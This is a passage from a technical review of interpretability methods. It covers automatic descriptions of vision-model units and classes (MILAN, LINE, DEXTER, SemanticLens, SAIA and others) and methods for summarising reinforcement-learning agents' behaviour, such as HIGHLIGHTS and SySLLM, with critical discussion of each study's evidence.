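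Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on this collection. A captioning model estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person shown the exemplars *E* would write the description *d*. A language model estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would write *d* about any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*).

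The first term rewards descriptions that fit the exemplars, and the second penalises those that people use for many units. When *λ* is 1, the score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the description becomes once someone has seen the exemplars. Statisticians call this pointwise mutual information.

Take an invented example with two candidate descriptions for the birds-and-poles unit, using natural logarithms:

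| Description | Probability given the exemplars | Probability for any unit | Score at *λ* = 1 | Score at *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.74 |
| birds and poles | 0.06 | 0.002 | 3.40 | −1.57 |

At *λ* = 1, "birds and poles" scores higher, because the exemplars make it 30 times more likely and "bird" only 3 times more likely. At *λ* = 0.2, "bird" scores higher, because the penalty for common phrases is too small to make up for the longer phrase's lower probability. The two score the same when *λ* is about 0.41.

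Hernandez and colleagues used *λ* = 0.2 in all their experiments. The full penalty tended to produce awkward English, because it discourages common words such as "the". The example shows that a value chosen for fluent wording can also favour vaguer descriptions. MILAN's search also favours ordinary descriptions. It looks for probable captions, keeping 50 candidates at a time, and applies the formula only to those left at the end, so an accurate but unusual phrase may never get a score.

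Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare MILAN's descriptions with human ones. They trained MILAN on six networks and tested it on the seventh. Across four image classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas 0.01 to 0.03. MILAN's captioning model alone, without the penalty for common phrases, scored 0.27 to 0.34, so the penalty added 0.01 to 0.08.

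MILAN's scores look low, but people's descriptions of the same exemplars also vary. The formulas score very low partly because of how they are written. BERTScore compares texts, so "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would do badly against "vertical rails" even if both picked out the same pixels. Hernandez and colleagues add that the formulas used a smaller vocabulary than their version of Network Dissection.

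MILAN was less reliable on unfamiliar networks. After training on image generators, it scored 0.27 on classifiers. Some of its errors were obvious. It described one unit as "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For a unit that a person had labelled "sea life", it gave only "similar color patterns". In another case, it described the surroundings instead of the highlighted regions.

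### What researchers did with MILAN's descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues treated agreement with annotators as a basic check. They argued that the real test is whether descriptions lead people to something useful, and they examined this in three ways.

In one experiment, researchers described every unit in a ResNet, then deleted units 2% at a time in an order set by the wording of the descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when they started with units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted units at random. Deleting units whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", did less harm than random deletion. The descriptions therefore carry some information about which units matter to the output, but the result concerns large groups of units and doesn't show that any particular description is right.

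The second experiment audited classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces, which researchers sometimes use to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues examined units in 12 such classifiers and in matching ones trained on the original photographs. They showed all the classifiers unblurred images, searched the units' descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", and checked the results by hand. They found 213 face-selective units in the classifiers trained on the originals and 142, about a third fewer, in those trained on blurred photographs. Several of these 142 responded preferentially, though not exclusively, to female faces or to Asian faces.

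In the audit, the descriptions let people search thousands of units by typing a few words, and the exemplar images let them confirm what they had found. The counts leave out any face-selective unit that MILAN described in other terms.

In the third experiment, Hernandez and colleagues tried to repair a classifier that relied on a spurious feature. They built a training set of ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the photographs. In the test set, every photograph carried a random class name, which was usually wrong. The classifier classified 58.8% of these photographs correctly, compared with 69.9% of photographs without the misleading text.

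MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Hernandez and colleagues deleted these units one by one, starting with those whose removal least reduced accuracy on validation images without misleading text. Deleting just 13 raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the gap. When they ignored the descriptions and deleted units in the same kind of order, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the descriptions did help.

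The 4.9-point gain depends on using misleading photographs to decide when to stop deleting. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points, which is the fairer estimate for someone who suspects a problem but has no test set that reveals it.

### Letting general-purpose models propose and test

MILAN learned from a fairly small set of human examples, and improving it would require collecting more. Later methods use models that others have already trained on much larger collections of images and text. One of them is Describe-and-Dissect, the system presented in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. It works in three steps:

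1. It adds crops of the most active regions to the original images and selects the images and crops with the highest activations.
2. An image-captioning model describes each one separately. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what they share.
3. An image generator makes ten pictures for each description. The program runs them through the network under study and chooses a description by combining how highly its pictures rank in activation with how closely they resemble the exemplars.

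Step 3 can expose a coincidence in the original images. If every photograph of a pole also contained a bird, captions alone could not show which one the unit responded to, but a generated picture of a bare pole could. In a large study, crowd workers judged which label best suited a unit's exemplars, and they chose the Describe-and-Dissect label more than twice as often as the label from the strongest earlier method. The study did not test whether the labels helped people predict the unit's behavior.

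Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates only once, whereas MAIA, an agent introduced in 2024, can keep experimenting. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIA as a language model that also takes images and has tools for selecting exemplars, generating pictures and editing them. Such an agent could remove the pole from a photograph of a perched bird, record the change in activation and use the result to plan another experiment. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that these agents are large, complicated and themselves hard to understand.

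LINE uses a loop to find a concept that describes a unit in a vision model. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly activate the unit and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the list to propose a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE returns whichever concept has the highest score. For one unit, the initial list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting".

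Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks, using the CoSy benchmark. One of its measures is the probability that an image generated from the description activates the unit more than a control image does, so a random description would score about 0.5. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. INVERT, which also builds logical formulas, averaged 0.82, and Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.76. LINE's largest lead over the next best method on any one network was 0.18.

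The benchmark favours LINE, because LINE searches for words whose generated pictures activate the unit, and the benchmark tests almost the same thing. Both used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different one, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also ran a test on real images, measuring the correlation between a unit's activation on each image and how well the label matched that image according to another image-text model. LINE again came first on average, at 0.047, with Describe-and-Dissect at 0.041 and the other two at 0.024. This lead is much smaller than the one on the benchmark, and Describe-and-Dissect beat LINE on both networks trained on scenes. All the correlations are close to zero, so by this measure even the best labels account for very little of how a unit behaves across a whole dataset.

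Describe-and-Dissect scored surprisingly low on the benchmark, given that people had preferred its labels. A fault in its original code lowered its results on transformers, a newer type of network, but the method also trailed CLIP-Dissect on the four networks the fault did not affect. The ranking of description methods therefore depends on the test used.

The language model proposed the winning label for 25% of units on average. For the rest, the winning label was one of the ImageNet class names LINE started with. Starting from those names can also mislead LINE, which failed on a unit for graduation clothes because none of its starting labels was related to them. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that for a unit with several functions, the loop may explore only one. They also expect difficulties with medical and satellite images, which general image generators may not depict well. They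 did not compare LINE with MAIA, so the results don't show whether LINE's simpler loop matches an agent that can edit images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues checked some labels more directly by erasing the named object from a photograph and leaving the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding unit almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than a match with exemplars, since the background stayed the same. But the image editor sometimes failed to remove the object or added flaws, and in those cases the activation was of little use for judging the label.

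### Activating the feature and asking for a description

All the methods so far start from images that activate a unit. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, started from the feature. Their method works on models in which a vision network passes its activations to a language model. They gave the vision network a blank white image, added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to its activations at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the image. If the feature stands for tree branches, the language model should describe branches even though the image is blank.

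This intervention, known as steering, needs no image collection and only one pass through the model per feature. The resulting description reflects what the language model outputs when the feature is active, whereas exemplars show what activates it, so the description offers partly independent evidence. Ferrando and colleagues checked that the descriptions depended on the particular feature. Steering with random directions of the same strength, or with the directions of other features, gave substantially worse results.

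On its own, steering mostly did worse than describing exemplars. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on features from the middle layers of two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and compared it with giving the same language model the five strongest exemplars. They scored each description by the probability that an image generated from it would activate the feature more than a random photograph would. Steering scored 0.68 for Gemma 3 and 0.66 for InternVL3, while descriptions of exemplars scored between 0.72 and 0.79, depending on how the images marked the active region. Steering did about as well as exemplars on a different measure, the overlap between the region the description named and the region where the feature was active.

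Ferrando and colleagues got the best results when they showed the language model the exemplars and activated the feature at the same time. Scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.84, about 0.05 to 0.07 higher than with exemplars alone, and the combined method also led or tied on their other measures. But even after choosing the best of the three descriptions for each feature, they discarded about a third of the features in one layer because the descriptions fell below modest minimum scores.

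Steering may help because exemplars have more in common than the feature itself. One feature's exemplars led the language model to write "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and the combined method gave "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues call the error in the first description contextual bias. Among the 300 features in each model for which steering and exemplars differed most in overlap score, they counted those for which steering described a background but the exemplars led to a description of an animal. With heatmaps on the exemplars, this happened for 125 of the 300 in each model. The combined method reduced the number only slightly, to 116 and 117.

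These counts come from cases selected for disagreement between the methods, so they don't measure how common the error is overall. They also depend on steering's answer being correct, which its better overlap scores give some reason to believe.

Larger language models gave better descriptions, with scores on Gemma 3 rising as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Steering also brought out some simpler visual features, such as textures, and some for depth and perspective. But it works only on a vision network connected to a language model that can interpret its activations, so it can't be applied to an ordinary ResNet classifier.

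When steering and exemplars led to similar descriptions of a feature, the description based on exemplars usually scored higher than when the two descriptions differed. A person reviewing thousands of features could therefore start with those whose descriptions differ.

### How to show exemplars to a machine

A program that describes exemplars needs some way to find the active region, and each way of marking it has drawbacks. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that cropping explains Describe-and-Dissect's weak scores. A tight crop may be impossible to recognise, so the captioning model produces broad phrases such as "various perched creatures".

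Ferrando and colleagues compared masks, which hide everything outside the active region, with heatmaps, which leave the whole image visible and colour the region. For Gemma 3, heatmaps gave a better score on generated images, 0.79 compared with 0.72. But with heatmaps, the language model mistakenly described an animal instead of the background for 125 of the 300 selected features, compared with only 23 with masks. Seeing the surroundings helps the model recognise what is in the region, but can also lead it to describe the surroundings instead.

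Only one group has reported the effect of adding heatmaps to exemplars. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied features in the language-model part of a model that answers questions about images. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to five strongly activating examples, each an image with its text, and asked for a one-sentence description. They then gave it a new set of examples, some that activated the feature and some chosen at random, and asked which ones matched the description. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of chosen examples that activated the feature with the share of activating examples that were chosen, and has a maximum of 1.

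A second version overlaid the images with heatmaps from the attention heads that contributed most to the feature. Attention heads pass information between positions in the input, and the heatmaps show which parts of the image they drew on. Naghashyar and colleagues report that the heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

That would be a large gain, but the only evidence for it is one sentence in an appendix, which describes the results as early and doesn't give the number of features or the spread of scores. GPT-4o-mini also saw the heatmaps when it judged the new examples, so the overlays may have made the matching easier without improving the descriptions. The same group's follow-up, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), repeats the sentence without adding data. A machine both wrote and checked the descriptions, so the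 result doesn't show whether a heatmap would help a person understand the feature.

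## How can a whole image classifier be described in one report?

Hundreds of units may contribute to a classifier's answer of "dog sled", so instead of describing each unit, some researchers try to describe the whole output class in a page of prose. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this without any photographs. It needs the trained classifier, including its weights, and several ready-made models that choose words, draw pictures and write text.

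### How DEXTER finds words for a class

DEXTER is a form of activation maximisation that searches over words instead of pixels. It begins with an unfinished sentence, "a picture of a … with … and …", and repeats four steps:

1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, scores about 30,000 candidates for each blank. Left alone, it would prefer whatever is common in English. DEXTER therefore puts a soft prompt in front of the sentence, which is a list of 768 numbers that takes the place of a word but need not match any real one. Changing the numbers changes which words BERT prefers.
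2. The program picks a word for each blank and passes the sentence to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which draws it.
3. The classifier scores the picture. The loss is −log *n*, where *n* is the probability it gives to the class under study. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
4. The program works backwards through the classifier, the image generator and BERT to find how each of the 768 numbers affects the loss, then adjusts them slightly. Nothing else changes.

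Choosing a word is all or nothing, so it would normally block the gradient in step 4. DEXTER avoids this with the Gumbel-softmax, a standard technique that picks a single word but computes the gradient as if the choice were gradual.

*DiffExplainer* (2024), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, fed its soft prompt straight to the image generator. It produced pictures but no readable words, because the prompt was only a list of numbers. DEXTER routes the search through BERT, which restricts it to real words.

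The detour also made the search much harder. The gradient passed through so many stages that it was too small by the time it reached the soft prompt, and the search slowed down or failed. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss with a shorter route. For each blank, the program remembers the word that has gone with the best classifier scores so far and rewards BERT for predicting it. For one class, the total loss is

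−log *n* − Σ log *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the probability that BERT gives to the remembered word for blank *i*. A word can also do well once by luck, so the program compares averages. Suppose the remembered word has a loss of 0.9. If "tower" scores 0.7 once but 1.5 another time, its average is 1.1 and the program ignores it. If "snow" scores 0.6 and 0.8, its average is 0.7 and it becomes the new target.

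To measure the effect of the second loss, the researchers took the final words for 30 ImageNet classes, drew 100 pictures from each set of words and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. The average was 75.43 pictures per class with the second loss and 11.83 without it.

The prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name scored 64.73, compared with 75.43 for DEXTER's words. Earlier annotators had judged the main features of half the classes to be spurious, and for those classes DEXTER's words raised the score from 43.06 to 63.00. For the other half, where the main features belonged to the object, the score rose only from 86.40 to 87.86. DEXTER's words therefore raise the score most when a classifier relies on things that the class name leaves out, which is also when a report is most useful. But the scores varied a great deal from class to class.

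### From pictures to prose

To report on a class, DEXTER collects 50 generated pictures that the classifier assigns to it. GPT-4o mini describes each picture in one sentence. A second instance of the model receives the class name and the 50 captions, and writes a report on the attributes the classifier seems to use. The report must end by stating whether the class is biased, and why. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class on three high-end processors, and the pictures and report take about 15 seconds more. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week.

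The model that writes the report is not given the pictures, the classifier's scores, or any information about pictures that failed. If most captions mention snow, the classifier may depend on snow, or Stable Diffusion may tend to draw it. The captioning instructions can also shape the conclusions. They include a request for the ethnicity and age of any person shown, so these attributes reach the report whether or not the classifier uses them.

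Reports on the same class can still help compare classifiers. DEXTER labeled "lion" unbiased in all four classifiers tested and "baseball player" biased in all four, which suggests that the baseball player bias comes from the training photographs. It labeled "jeep" biased in an ordinary ResNet but not in a more robust version.

### The dog sled

Salient ImageNet, an annotated part of ImageNet, lists the five most active features for each class in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet and marks each as core or spurious. All five for the "dog sled" class are spurious. DEXTER produced a picture and a text for each of these features, and none of the five included a sled.

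The researchers chose this class because annotators had already marked all five features as spurious, so DEXTER did not discover the problem. It did produce a compatible account without using the photographs. The classifier may still use sleds, because features outside the top five may respond to them.

DEXTER's report on the dogsled class mentioned snowy landscapes, particular dog breeds, and people with animals. When the researchers later added these details to the prompt "a picture of a dogsled", the classifier recognised 100 out of 100 generated pictures, up from 98. The original prompt left almost no room for improvement, and an image generator would probably draw snow around a dog sled anyway. Pictures of a sled on sand, or of huskies in snow without a sled, would have been more informative.

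### Testing the reports for invented details

The dog sled pictures were part of a wider test of whether the language model had invented its claims. For each of the 30 classes, GPT-4o mini extracted visual details from the report, and the researchers added them to the plain prompt. On average, the classifier recognised 81.06 of 100 pictures with the added details and 64.73 without them, a gain of 16.33 points (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The largest fall was 17 points for "rifle", where the report mentioned people in dark clothing.

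The evidence is mixed for Carnemolla and colleagues' conclusion that the reports reflect the classifier's own decision-making. A detail can raise the score by making the classifier more confident or by helping the image generator draw the object. The classifier never recognised the object in images generated from "A picture of a puck", but adding ice hockey play and clashes between players to the prompt raised the score to 79. The classifier may rely on hockey players, or Stable Diffusion may have needed the context to draw a recognisable puck. The "space bar" result is harder to explain by better drawing, because its score rose from 6 to 57 when the prompt mentioned grid layouts, framed artworks and black-and-white imagery, which wouldn't help anyone draw a keyboard.

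The researchers did not run a control that added equally long but irrelevant details. Class descriptions written by ChatGPT partly make up for this. They scored 59.87, lower than the class name alone, so extra words don't automatically improve the score.

The researchers also tested whether a misleading start would distort the result. They made the first target a wrong word, such as "lion" when the class was "tiger". The average score was 76.8, compared with 75.4 for an ordinary start, so the search recovered. For "patio", one ordinary search began with "head" and "book", then moved through "window", "house" and "courtyard" before reaching "patio".

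The planted words show that the search can escape a bad starting point, but they don't remove the biases that BERT and Stable Diffusion introduce at every step, such as a tendency to draw one kind of person for a given age or job.

### What 100 people judged

One hundred paid online workers took part in DEXTER's two-part user study. In the first part, each worker saw 15 pairs of images. Each pair contained a photograph with a heatmap marking the region that a feature responded to, and a picture generated by DEXTER or DiffExplainer. The workers chose the kind of similarity they saw between the marked region and the generated picture, such as shape, colour or context, or answered "none".

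Participants more often saw similarities of meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and similarities of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. They also chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032). One would expect this from the systems' designs, because searching through words, as DEXTER does, finds nameable things more easily than textures.

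In the second part, the workers rated reports on classifiers that sorted faces into two age groups, 20–29 and 50–59. The researchers had trained one classifier on balanced data and another on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER wrote a report on each age group for each classifier. Workers gave the four reports an average of 4.01 out of 5.

But the researchers gave the workers the answer in the question. For the biased classifier, they stated that the training data contained too many men and asked whether the report accurately identified gender bias. A report that lists many possible biases will do well on such a question. The report on the younger group began with skin tone and idealised facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men, which was the bias the researchers had introduced. To test whether the reports are informative,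 the researchers could have hidden the training data from the workers and asked them to identify the biased classifier.

They also compared each report with one the same language model wrote from captions of real training photographs. The average similarity in meaning was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Both reports followed the same instructions and described the same class, which makes the high score less impressive. The researchers did not say how similar the reports on the biased and balanced classifiers were to each other.

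Neither part of the study included a group that saw only ordinary exemplars or a group that read only text. The first part used real photographs only as the standard against which workers judged the generated pictures. Participants did not have to predict what a classifier would do with a new image. The study therefore supports the modest conclusions that DEXTER's pictures match the meaning of the marked regions better than DiffExplainer's do, and that people who know about a bias find the reports reasonable.

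### Starting from a classifier's mistakes

With labelled photographs, researchers can examine a classifier's mistakes directly. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) presents Bias-to-Text, which captions misclassified photographs and extracts the words that keep appearing. In ImageNet, it found a link between "bee" and "flower".

*LADDER* (2024) looks for error slices, which are groups of images within a class on which the classifier does much worse than on the class as a whole. For example, a classifier may detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, less reliably in patients without a chest tube, because the training images of treated patients often show one. LADDER uses a language model to propose such explanations from cases where the classifier has low confidence.

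DEXTER's words can serve the same purpose. Two standard datasets make this easy to measure. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear against a matching background. For the Waterbirds classifier, DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds.

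The researchers used CLIP to find photographs that matched the words for the opposite class, such as a landbird over water. They then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the group it classified least accurately. The table gives the percentage accuracy on that group.

| Method | Source of the words or groups | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 47.7 | 62.6 |
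| Retraining with true groups | human labels | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| Bias-to-Text | captions of errors | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| LADDER | low-confidence cases | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| DEXTER | the classifier alone | 91.3 | 90.5 |

All the methods that use words perform similarly, and about as well as human labels. DEXTER finds its words without photographs, but sorting the images and retraining the classifier require the training data. The benchmark tests only four words per class, so it doesn't show whether the prose of a full report is accurate.

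Captions of errors show where a classifier fails on a particular dataset, but they miss weaknesses that the dataset doesn't expose. DEXTER can find something that activates a class even if no available photograph contains it, but it can't show whether that thing causes mistakes in practice.

### Auditing a class through its units

SemanticLens, the searchable map of units by Dreyer and colleagues, can also produce an account of a whole class. The user first writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. For the class "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees and carts. The program then scores each unit *u* against each list:

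*a* = max [*s*(*c*, *u*) − *s*(∅, *u*)],

where *s* is similarity in CLIP's numerical form, *c* is any concept on the list and ∅ is an empty phrase. The program also estimates how much each unit contributes to the answer "ox". The result is a chart that shows whether the important units match valid concepts, spurious ones or neither.

A person needs to examine the units that match neither. Among such units for "ox", Dreyer and colleagues found some that respond to palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. They then generated pictures of a person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The classifier put "ox" among its five most likely answers for more than half of these pictures. Pictures with only one of the three features had much less effect. The dog sled report lacks this kind of test, which shows that spurious features can affect the classifier's answer even when the object is absent.

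An audit of 26 other ImageNet classes found that the classifier used spurious or background features for every one, including snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates part of this search by looking for features that a classifier relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data. Its examples are graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

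A skin cancer classifier shows how incomplete such an audit can be. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to find units that responded to red skin, plasters and rulers, then removed 40 of the 512 units in one layer. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly. But when they gave the images a reddish tint, accuracy on images without melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the classifier much less sensitive to the artefacts, so these features also affected its answers through routes other than the labelled units.

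### Reports on closed models, and reports that predict

DEXTER and SemanticLens both need access to the inside of the classifier, which companies often don't provide. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with two language model agents. One suggests a change to the prompt based on whether the class probability rose or fell, and the other rewrites the prompt. The method returns five words per class. It takes up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or just over four hours.

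On a ResNet, UNBOX's words were closer in meaning to the class name (0.64) than DEXTER's (0.47), but not as close as CLIP-Dissect's (0.77). On a transformer, UNBOX scored highest, at 0.49. But closeness to the class name is a poor measure of whether the words accurately describe what the classifier learned. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues found that the transformer labelled scenes of people typing as "space bar", whether or not the key was visible. An accurate description of that behavior would score lower because it differs from the class name. UNBOX also struggled with howler monkeys, whose photographs contain dense leaves with textures that are hard to describe. The paper lists human validation among its contributions but reports no study with people.

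*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that checks a description before accepting it. SAIA experiments with generated and edited images until it has a hypothesis, such as "the model detects teddy bears in educational settings". It then generates images that should score high or low if the hypothesis is right. If the classifier's scores don't match the predictions, SAIA revises the hypothesis and tries again.

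To test SAIA's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known flaws, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the bird isn't on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better than descriptions based only on exemplars. This test favours SAIA, because SAIA checks its own descriptions in a similar way. For classifiers with strong flaws, GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true flaw and chose SAIA's over those of other methods only about 60% of the time.

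SAIA did worse when a classifier had two flaws. It found both in 80% of cases where the classifier needed the two attributes together, but in only 20% where either was enough. There were just five classifiers of each kind. A real classifier may have several independent shortcuts, and if an agent stops at the first, its report will leave out the rest.

Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, question whether users want a single report, arguing that people usually have a specific question, such as whether a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves. Their system stores explanations of individual decisions in a database, and a language model translates each question into a database query. Their main version returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 test questions, compared with 74.4% for a program that matched fixed patterns of words. These figures measure how often each program interpreted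 the questions correctly. The answers can be only as accurate as the stored explanations, and Vasu and Mangannavar did not test whether the system helped people understand the classifier.

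## How can an agent's behaviour be summarised?

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per photograph, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. An agent might be a program that plays a game or steers a robot. Many agents learn a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation it might observe. Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so researchers summarise its behaviour by either showing a few chosen moments on video or describing recurring patterns in words.

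### Why a few clips can mislead

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. One agent played well. The second reacted to cars that were still far away, and often ran out of moves. The third had such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never reached the other side in 2,000 test games.

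The researchers used 11 methods to choose clips of each agent. They analysed answers from 77 people, who each watched the clips chosen by six of these methods and judged where each player normally spent its time. The table shows how far their answers were from the truth for five of the methods, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

| Moments in the clips | Good player | Over-cautious player | Water-avoiding player |
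|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to the agent | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Least favourable | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Least certain choice of action | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Most frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| One of each type | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

People who saw favourable moments judged the good player fairly accurately but badly misjudged the other two agents. No single type of moment worked for all three agents, and someone who doesn't yet know the agent can't tell which type to choose. The mixed selection avoided the largest errors, though it also had six clips while the others had four.

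### Choosing the moments that matter: HIGHLIGHTS

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects moments in which the choice of action matters most. It relies on the agent's Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

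*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), taken over all actions *a*.

In an invented example from Frogger, the four possible moves on open grass have Q-values between 88 and 90, so the importance is 2. Beside a passing car, waiting is worth 90 and stepping forward 10, so the importance is 80, and this second moment goes into the video.

The program runs the agent through many episodes, which are complete attempts at the task, and keeps a fixed number of states. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one kept, the program replaces the old state with the new one. It also saves the moments just before and after each state, so that the clip makes sense. A recurring important situation could fill the whole video, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, and replaces that one only if the new state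 is more important.

The formula sometimes needs adjusting to the game. In Pacman, some of the nine actions are redundant and always have low Q-values. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

Sequeira and Gervasio report that in the original study, people watched highlights of three Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time. They judged the agents' relative skill more accurately than people who saw other kinds of summary. But HIGHLIGHTS relies on Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that cars are dangerous will value waiting and stepping into the road about equally, so HIGHLIGHTS will score that moment as unimportant and probably leave out the mistake a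 viewer most needs to see.

### How viewers generalise from examples

Even well-chosen examples help only if viewers draw the right conclusions from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways people might do this. They might infer the agent's goals and plan how to achieve them, which corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning, or find the most similar example and copy its action, which corresponds to imitation learning. The researchers built summaries suited to each method, then ran a forward prediction test in which 147 people predicted an agent's actions in nine states that the summary did not contain.

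One agent used six blood measurements to choose among four treatments for a simulated HIV patient. Of the participants who saw this agent, 78% said they predicted its choices by copying similar examples. Participants whose summary suited this strategy were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the others and 25% for guessing.

The other agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and there the type of summary made no significant difference (38% and 37% correct, where guessing would give 20%). The test had a good chance of finding an effect if there was one, because the researchers had picked summaries and test states for which simulated readers did much better with a matching summary. The participants' own method seemed to matter more. Those who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. People chose their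 own method, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people.

### Putting the policy into words: SySLLM

Clips leave viewers to find the pattern for themselves. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, gave that job to a language model. Their system, SySLLM, works in four steps:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes, and a program with fixed rules turns each observation and action into English, such as the position of a key followed by "move forward".
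2. The program puts these captions in order, with the reward so far, into a prompt. The prompt also explains the task and lists topics to cover, including navigation, efficiency and the agent's field of vision.
3. GPT-4 Turbo writes ten draft summaries.
4. Another model turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists and keeps the draft that is fifth closest to the average.

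Drafts near the average tend to be general, and those far from it tend to focus on details, so the fifth is a compromise. None of the steps checks a draft against the episodes, so if most drafts share a mistake, the chosen one will probably contain it too.

Most of the agents worked in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In the Unlock task, an agent must pick up a key and open a door within 70 steps. The researchers tested three agents on it: a goal-directed one with a wide view, a short-sighted one that saw only a 3 by 3 area, and one that acted at random.

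They also tested two agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Its episodes are too long to fit in one prompt, so the language model summarised five episodes separately and then combined the results. In the newest version, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) generalise this procedure. The program splits a long log into parts, has the model summarise each one, and repeats the process on the summaries until they fit in one prompt, though each round could omit a rare behaviour.

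The 2026 version also gives a different randomness setting for the language model (0.5 instead of 0.2) and a different field of view for the goal-directed agent (7 by 7 instead of 11 by 11). The results from experts and users are the same in both versions, so these changes don't seem to reflect a new experiment.

### What the experts accepted

Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, checked SySLLM's summaries, with three assigned to each agent. They watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split every summary into separate claims and gave half a mark for a partial match. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary also contained. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that an expert accepted, including claims the expert had not thought of.

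For the six MiniGrid agents in this check, mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision was 0.819. With the two Crafter agents, the figures in the newest version are 0.840 and 0.839. Recall depended heavily on the expert. For the goal-directed agent, it was 0.50 for one expert and 0.92 for another.

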